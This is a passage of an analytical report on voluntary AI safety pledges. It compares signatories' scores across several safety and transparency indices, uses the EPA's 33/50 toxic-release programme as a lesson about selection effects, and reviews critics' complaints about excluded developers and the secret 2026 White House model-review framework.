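Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights, and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it met an indicator and zero otherwise, so a zero may mean only that the company published nothing on the subject. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

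| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Palantir 46.7%, Cohere 43.3%, Scale AI 40.0%, Adobe 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

Two of these scores differ from the paper's text, which gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7% each. With those figures, the September average would be 42.9%. The paper's points grid gives Palantir 14 points and Scale AI 12, and these totals produce the published 44.6%. Adobe has 11 of 30 points in both the text and the grid. The researchers awarded Palantir its three extra points, for protecting model weights, by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier developer.

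Wang and colleagues report that earlier signatories scored higher, and that members of the Frontier Model Forum did too, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. These findings largely overlap, because the July 2023 signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Without Inflection, the July average rises from 69.0% to 74.4%, the same as the Forum's. Inflection scored no better than Adobe or Stability AI, despite signing in July.

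The researchers considered whether the July companies did better because they had longer to publish documents. They doubted it, since both groups had more than 15 months, and suggested that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. This selection explanation is more convincing, because the July group's head start was only 53 days. Time may matter more for Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off.

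Company size may also matter, since a large firm can afford to hire people to write safety documents, but it doesn't fully explain the scores, because Apple and Nvidia are far larger than Anthropic and both scored much lower. The six leaders all build or sell frontier general-purpose models, which is also the best guess at why the White House wanted them.

The scoring rules account for a little of the gap. Forum membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that circulates information about risks. Those two points make up less than 7 percentage points of a gap of nearly 34. Other rules narrowed the gap. Companies whose models produce no audio or images, most of them outside the Forum, received all four points for marking AI-generated content, as many as Apple earned in total.

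Companies also earned some points for things they did before they signed. Salesforce got its point for protecting children based on a 2019 source. Scale AI and Stability AI got their points for outside red-teaming by taking part in the DEF CON exercise, which both had joined before they signed. Hugging Face, which never signed, had joined it too and might well have earned the same point.

Wang and colleagues scored only the sixteen signatories, and nobody scored those companies on the same indicators before July 2023. Their results therefore rank signatories against one another, but cannot show whether signatories behave better than other developers or better than they used to. Wang and colleagues seem aware of this, because they recommend that companies report on each promise six months after signing, partly to clarify what the companies would have done anyway.

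### Scores for developers outside the pledges

Later assessments include some non-signatories. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0.

| Company | Score | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
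| Anthropic | 2.66 | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Signed | Refused |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | Signed | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Not signed | No public position |
| xAI | 0.65 | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not signed | No public position |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Signed | Signed |

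The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.67. The three leading companies account for most of the difference, and the other four signatories average 0.80, only slightly above the non-signatories. Alibaba Cloud outscored two signatories, xAI and Mistral, and DeepSeek outscored Mistral.

Both non-signatories are Chinese, so any effect of signing is mixed up with any effect of country. Their closest match is Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory on the list, which scored 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. None of the three has published the safety framework that the Seoul text asks for. The Future of Life Institute attributes all three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, not to their own safety leadership. A sample of one signatory and two non-signatories is far too small to support a conclusion, but it shows no sign that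 signing at Seoul made a Chinese developer safer.

Signing also counts directly toward a company's score on the index. Three of the index's ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it signed the EU code, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Their answers may have raised their grades, or companies with more to report may have been more willing to reply.

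The institute also selected its companies. It looked for developers that had the most capable models, or had built such models before and were still investing, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The Seoul list followed similar reasoning, so most of the companies the institute chose had already signed at Seoul. The index does not cover companies such as Databricks or Aleph Alpha, which attended Bletchley but did not sign at Seoul.

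Selection by the convener cannot explain differences between signers and non-signers of the EU code, because the code was open to companies to sign. Meta, which refused to sign, outscored Mistral and xAI, but the other three full signatories outscored Meta. These results are what one would expect if a company's decision on the code reflected its legal strategy as much as its safety work.

A company also remains a signatory while its practices change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) placed Meta in the lower group with xAI and three Chinese companies, well behind the leading three. By the following summer, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, with no change to their pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all remain Seoul signatories, but according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even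 as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies outside the pledges, but it measures openness, not safety. Its 100 indicators range from training data and energy use to government contracts. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, six of which had signed the White House commitments.

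| Group | Companies | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Of the six White House signatories, IBM came first with a score of 95, and the other five are in the middle group. The seven remaining companies range from near the top to the bottom. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are on neither the White House list nor the Seoul list, scored higher than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Midjourney, also on neither list, tied for last with xAI.

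Selection affects this index as well. Wan and colleagues asked companies to write their own transparency reports, and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Five of the six White House signatories wrote one, but only two of the seven non-signatories did, Writer and AI21 Labs, and both scored very well. Some of the signatories' advantage therefore probably reflects their willingness to cooperate with the researchers.

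### An environmental pledge with a record of invitations

An older programme in a different industry shows what researchers can do when they know whom the convener invited. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme was called 33/50 after its targets of a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, measured from 1988. Joining was voluntary, but companies already had to report their releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers could see what both joiners and non-joiners had released before the programme began.

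The EPA started with the companies that released the most. Its final record of the programme, EPA (1999), counts invitations and acceptances by wave.

| Companies | Contacted | Number | Joined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest releasers | March 1991 | 509 | 328 | 64% |
| Second wave | July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% |
| Newer to the register | July 1992 to January 1994 | 2,512 | 140 | 6% |
| Never contacted | – | 2,612 | 7 | 0.3% |
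| Total | | 10,167 | 1,294 | 13% |

Even here, the number of invitations varies with the source. In an early announcement, the EPA said it had invited 600 companies in the first round, while Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* put the number at 555. The final figure is 509 because the agency corrected its mailing lists and some companies merged. The 328 companies that joined are 55%, 59% or 64% of the first round, depending on the figure used.

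The programme succeeded by its own measure, but the companies that joined were already cutting their releases faster than the others before it began. Between 1988 and 1995, participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 64%, compared with 40% for the other companies. Between 1988 and 1990, before the first invitation, participants' releases had already fallen by 20% and the other companies' by 7%. About a third of the cut that participants made by 1995 therefore happened before the programme existed.

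The EPA's totals also give a rough test of whether joining sped up the decline. Before the programme, participants' releases fell by about 10.8% a year and the others' by 3.6%. From 1990 to 1995 the rates were 14.6% and 8.5%. Both declines sped up, but the non-participants' sped up slightly more, so the gap in annual rates narrowed from 7.2 to 6.1 percentage points. These figures are too crude to prove that the programme had no effect. Early cuts may have been easier than later ones, and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol reduced releases in both groups. But the figures do show how misleading it can be to compare participants' total decline of 64% with the others' 40%.

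Economists tried to correct for selection by modelling which companies joined. They usually estimated how likely each company or plant was to join, based on features such as its size and past releases, and then adjusted for that likelihood when comparing releases. In a review of this work, Innes and Sam (2008) note that larger companies were more likely to join, and that motives for joining included green marketing and the risk of legal liability. The EPA had promised not to give companies that declined any special scrutiny, so fear of the regulator should have mattered less than it did with the EU code.

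Economists disagreed about the effect of the EPA's 33/50 Program. Some, such as Khanna and Damon in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), studied whole firms. Bi and Khanna (2012) call the firm-level evidence mixed, and they used each plant's own participation status because a parent company could join without enrolling all its plants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied only plants whose parent firms had committed to the programme. Releases from these plants fell between 1991 and 1995, but they concluded that participation had not caused the fall. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash are more positive in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*. They found that such a programme can lead companies to adopt more measures against pollution, some of which outlast it, though it can also steer them towards less desirable methods.

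### What the invitation record makes measurable

The EPA's "non-participants" comparison group contains 8,873 companies, of which 2,605 were never invited and 6,268 were invited but did not join. Because the agency recorded whom it contacted, researchers can exclude the uninvited companies and compare joiners only with companies that had the same offer. EPA records don't show which of the 6,268 declined and which ignored the letter, so the number that actually refused is unknown.

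Only 7 of the 2,612 uninvited companies joined, although the programme was well publicised. Many had appeared on the register late and had less time to join, but the figure still suggests that companies rarely join without being asked. This is one more reason to doubt that every company that stayed silent after a general welcome, like the one the White House offered in July 2023, should be counted as having refused.

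Researchers can also use uninvited companies to look for an effect of the invitation itself. A company that gets a letter from a regulator about its pollution may clean up without signing anything. If many did so, the joiners would look no better than the invited companies that stayed out, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the programme achieved nothing. Comparing both groups with similar companies that the regulator never contacted would reveal the mistake.

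The record also shows which way the conveners' choice of companies skewed the results. The EPA first approached the worst polluters, the 509 companies that accounted for about two-thirds of all releases in 1988. Judging by their lists, the White House and Seoul conveners mostly approached leading developers, several of which already had safety teams.

AI researchers could recover some of the missing data by applying Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators, which rely on public documents, to archived web pages from June 2023. Scoring both signatories and non-signatories would show how much they differed before anyone signed. The late signatories would also be a natural comparison group for the first seven in the weeks before the late group joined, though 53 days is very little time for a company to change its practices.

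Even if the governments published every invitation, the small number of refusals would still limit comparisons. The EPA's first wave alone contained 181 companies that did not join, enough for statisticians to match joiners with similar non-joiners. For the White House or Seoul pledge, there may be only two or three invited companies that did not sign, or none. If there were none, researchers could compare the signatories only with developers that had not been invited.

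## What critics said about the excluded firms

Critics of the AI pledges had no record of invitations like the EPA's. Some blamed the conveners for inviting too few companies, or the wrong ones. Others blamed the missing companies for not joining, which is fair only if the conveners had invited them.

Critics complained that the conveners favoured established firms, left out important developers, drew up their lists in private talks, and asked companies with little in common to make the same promises. They made most of these complaints in 2023 and repeated several in August 2026, when the Trump administration showed selected companies a framework for reviewing AI models and declined to publish it.

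### A framework that officials would not publish

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which the government could review powerful AI models before release. They met the 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

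On 4 August officials presented the framework to invited companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described a smaller audience of "a handful of tech firms", and a source gave Nolan (2026) a similar description in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

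According to leaked terms reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days before release, the developer's own employees have only limited access to the model. The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download.

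The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. But Forlini also reported that in June the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again. A developer that knew this might hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration has not named the participants, so outsiders know even less about who accepted than they do for the published pledges.

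### Rules that suit established firms

In the NPR report that Michigan Public carried in July 2023, Victor Menaldo, a professor of political economy at the University of Washington, said that established firms could "kind of game it to benefit them" while "the newcomers don't have a say". His remarks were brief, but the argument behind them seems to run like this:

1. Officials settle the text of a pledge with a few established companies.
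2. Those companies steer it towards practices that they already follow or can easily afford.
3. The text becomes a standard for everyone, through a law, government contracts or customers' expectations.
4. Newer companies then have to meet a standard that costs them relatively more and that they had no part in writing.

In the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported a similar fear among some experts and "upstart competitors" that the cost of complying would push smaller firms out. The worry is reasonable because some of these costs are no lower for a smaller company. If an outside audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.002% of revenue at a company with revenue of $100 billion and 20% at a start-up with revenue of $10 million.

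But those experts and competitors were worried about the regulation that politicians were then discussing, not the pledge. The pledge bound only its signatories, so it imposed no costs on a start-up that didn't sign. This is the best reply to Menaldo, because it refutes the third step of his argument. Officials had also said that other companies were welcome to join, but this is a weaker reply, because a company that signs a finished text has had no say in it.

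The evidence for the third step is mixed. Officials told NPR that they were preparing executive actions and working with Congress on legislation. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a "licensing regime for highly capable models", which would have applied to companies that had not signed. Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and Wang and colleagues count it as a source of mandatory requirements. His successor's administration rescinded the order but not the voluntary commitments. So for most of the period since 2023, the pledge has not been the basis of a federal standard for all companies.

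The second step is hard to check for 2023 because the administration did not publish drafts. Inflection, one of the seven, was a newcomer, and the September text suited a wider range of companies than the July one, so established firms did not get everything they wanted. The 2026 accord fits Menaldo's argument better, since Meta's chief executive wrote the first draft, according to press accounts. A month after the accord, Baker Botts noted that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat".

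Critics also applied the argument to the August framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition's complaint that keeping the framework secret entrenched the biggest laboratories while everyone else worked without knowing what it said. Large companies read the text first, but they may not have written it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details.

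It is also unclear whom the framework helps. Nolan reported one view that excluding open models might help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles, and an opposing view that these companies might lose customers to closed models that carried the government's approval. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, thought the burden fell on the large firms. He objected in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report, that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

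There is decent evidence that established companies were included earlier than newcomers, but much less that a pledge has harmed a newcomer. If the White House published its 2023 invitation list, the public would learn whether any newcomers had declined. Menaldo's complaint, however, is about influence over the wording, and outsiders would need the drafts and the companies' comments on them to test it.

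### Missing developers

A pledge reduces risk only where developers keep it. If a developer that can build a dangerous model has not signed, its models remain as risky as before, whether it refused, was never invited or missed a letter. Critics can therefore object to a company's absence without knowing the reason for it, but they cannot fairly blame the company unless they know that reason.

In July 2023, the distinction between declining and not being invited was lost most often in articles about Apple. Android Authority wrote that "Apple's choice to skip this meeting" called into question where it stood on AI safety, but gave no evidence that Apple had been invited. AppleInsider drew a similar conclusion. The first reply on its forum was "Tesla is also absent", and some readers argued that Apple had been right not to attend, which also assumes an invitation.

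Losey, who had read Amazon's absence from the Frontier Model Forum as recalcitrance, also miscounted the Forum's founders. The copy of his post on malware.news has the heading "Dissent in Big Tech Ranks Already?" and names only Amazon and Inflection as staying out, but Ee and O'Brien listed Meta as missing too.

Supporters of the pledge could also misread the list. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023), two analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that "all of the leading U.S. tech companies" had made clear their commitment to safe AI. Apple, IBM and Nvidia had not signed. Read literally, the sentence implied that those three either were not leading companies or did not care about safety.

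Complaints from July 2023 about xAI's absence are hard to find, which is unsurprising because the company was only a few weeks old. The Washington Times mentioned it that day as an example of Musk's fears about AI. The absence of open-model developers also got little attention, though Meta, the best-known American one, was on the list. Ee and O'Brien's criticism about open models concerned the text, which gave no guidance on how a company should decide whether to release its weights.

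By August 2026 critics had a stronger case about open models and Chinese developers. Nolan pointed out that the new framework seemed to exempt the models that worried Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These models were close behind the best American ones. She attributed the exemption to the framework's terms and did not suggest that the three companies had refused anything.

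| Pledge or framework | Missing developers | Who remarked on it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Apple | Android Authority | Apple's own choice |
| White House, July 2023 | Apple | AppleInsider | None, but the absence raised doubts about Apple |
| White House, July 2023 | Apple | Losey | Apparently no invitation, possibly a refusal |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese companies | Singer | Not necessarily a lack of interest |
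| Framework, August 2026 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Nolan | The framework covers only closed models |
| Framework, August 2026 | Smaller and open-source developers | Stan | The White House generally left them out of its talks |

A defender of the conveners can reply that some missing developers did not matter yet and that the lists grew. This reply is fairly convincing for Apple and xAI, since neither had a generative AI product on the market in July 2023 and both had signed a government pledge within a year or so.

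The reply works badly for the Chinese developers, which were on neither White House list and whose models had become strong by 2026. A defender could say that an American president has little hold over a company in Hangzhou, which may well be true but concedes that the lists left out strong developers. AFP thought the administration had probably exempted open models to help the United States compete with China, in which case the gap was deliberate.

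If the White House had published its invitation list in 2023, Android Authority could have checked whether Apple really skipped the meeting. A published list for Seoul would also show whether the Chinese companies were invited. If the conveners never approached Alibaba, they could start by writing to it, but if Alibaba declined, they need to find out what it objected to. Publishing the lists would not by itself put another developer under the pledge.

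### Closed talks

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the best-known objection to the private negotiations. In the institute's *Top Tech Firms Commit to AI Safeguards*, executive director Amba Kak said of the 2023 pledge, "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough." She argued that companies would almost certainly not volunteer for measures that threatened their business models, and that a broader public debate would raise them. By her reasoning, a text that officials and companies negotiate in private will tend to cover problems that are "comfortable to business as usual".

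Her example was the content of the list. The White House text has no promise about competition, and on bias and privacy the companies mainly promise to do research. Kak replied that plenty of research on both already existed but accountability was missing.

The European code of practice offers some support for her prediction. It came out of a much wider consultation and includes a chapter on copyright, a subject that the eight White House promises don't cover and that both xAI and Google complained about. This is only one comparison, and the code also rests on a law that requires a copyright policy, but it fits the idea that a wider discussion raises subjects companies would rather avoid.

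Michigan Public reported that the White House held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders in 2023. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that this was not enough, because companies with a financial stake were still at the forefront of the announcements. She thought corporate leaders should take part in the conversation but not lead it.

The best defence of private talks is speed. ITIF's analysts argued that officials can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws, and that working closely with industry experts was an advantage. Officials revised the 2023 text within two months, while the European code went through months of public drafting. But a public consultation on a short list of promises might have taken only weeks, and the White House would probably have had time for one.

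Conveners sometimes included critics. Kak was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table at Bletchley, according to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. She praised the commitments on testing models before release, and warned in her speech to government leaders and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to AI Now Institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023). The charge of closed talks is therefore weaker for that summit than for the White House pledge. But there is no public evidence that civil society groups helped draft the pledge that followed six months later.

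Other critics would have objected even if the talks had been open. EPIC wanted enforceable rules from Congress and regulators, and its statement contains no complaint about who took part. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the Associated Press that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges. Accountable Tech, another advocacy group, even applauded the administration for bringing the largest AI companies together in its *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023).

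The August 2026 talks were more closed than those of 2023 because the text was secret too. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. It complained that secrecy shut out Congress, independent experts and the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

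The critics disagreed about what should replace the administration's approach. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the administration was inventing a licensing regime in private that was more burdensome than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, who was co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the reviews in public.

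In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The signatories argued that secrecy would reduce public trust and that open discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). On 6 October the framework was still unpublished, and Democrats were still demanding answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

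The president's order partly explains the secrecy. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the threshold that determines which models the framework covers, and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". There may be good reasons for that, since a developer could use a published threshold to keep a model just below it. But the order does not classify the framework itself. An official said only that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", and the White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons.

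Secrecy also affects how outsiders should classify the companies that don't take part. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms without a briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. It would be unfair to call a firm a holdout for never submitting a model if it didn't know whether its models qualified or what it would be agreeing to. The White House did include more firms at times. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report that the start-up Reflection AI had attended a briefing in May with OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not establish what small firms in general knew in August.

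The evidence supports this criticism better than the complaint that pledges favour incumbents, since nobody disputes that officials held the talks privately. Publishing the August invitation list would show whether a "variety" of smaller companies attended or only a handful of firms. But the uninvited companies would still need the text before they could decide anything, and Kak's objection would remain because the talks would still have been private. The task force that Trump announced on 4 October is a more direct response. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, though the six companies had already signed the accord by then.

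### The same promises for different companies

Wang and colleagues criticised the White House list as too broad because officials had asked companies with different business models and places in the supply chain to make the same commitments, even the one on protecting model weights. They also warned that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action when a company changes nothing. These points suggest that a long list of signatories may reassure the public more than it should.

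The criticism that the promise to protect model weights fit some companies poorly is better supported by the text and the companies' businesses than by their scores. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero (ten if one counts the points that Palantir received by default). But the eleven include Meta, Cohere and Stability AI, which all build models, so a poor fit can't explain every zero. Some companies may also keep quiet about their security for fear of helping thieves, as the researchers acknowledge.

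The administration valued broad participation. The Washington Times reported that in 2024 the administration presented Apple's signature as strengthening the whole pledge. The idea is that each new signature makes the practices look more normal, which puts pressure on companies that haven't signed to adopt them. A business-software company that signs may also start asking its suppliers about red-teaming, even if it trains few models itself.

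This is plausible but almost untested. If a longer list of signatories spread the norms, companies that hadn't signed should have adopted the practices faster as the list grew, but nobody has scored those companies on the White House promises over time. New companies did take on the promises at Seoul, but the British and Korean governments approached them directly and would probably have done so whether or not Salesforce or Palantir had signed in Washington.

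Wang and colleagues proposed tailoring commitments either to named companies or to a layer of the supply chain, and stating clearly which companies belong to that layer. They noted that a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse had already adopted some of their recommendations. Under such a scheme, a company that adapts other developers' models might promise to test its own products and report problems to the original developer, but leave that developer to protect the model's weights.

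Published criteria would do more to answer this complaint than the other three. If the White House had explained in September 2023 why it was inviting chipmakers, data suppliers and software companies as well as developers, readers would have known not to treat Palantir's signature as equivalent to OpenAI's. Officials would also have had to explain what each kind of company was supposed to do. Publishing the invitation list would add little, because the complaint is about companies that signed.
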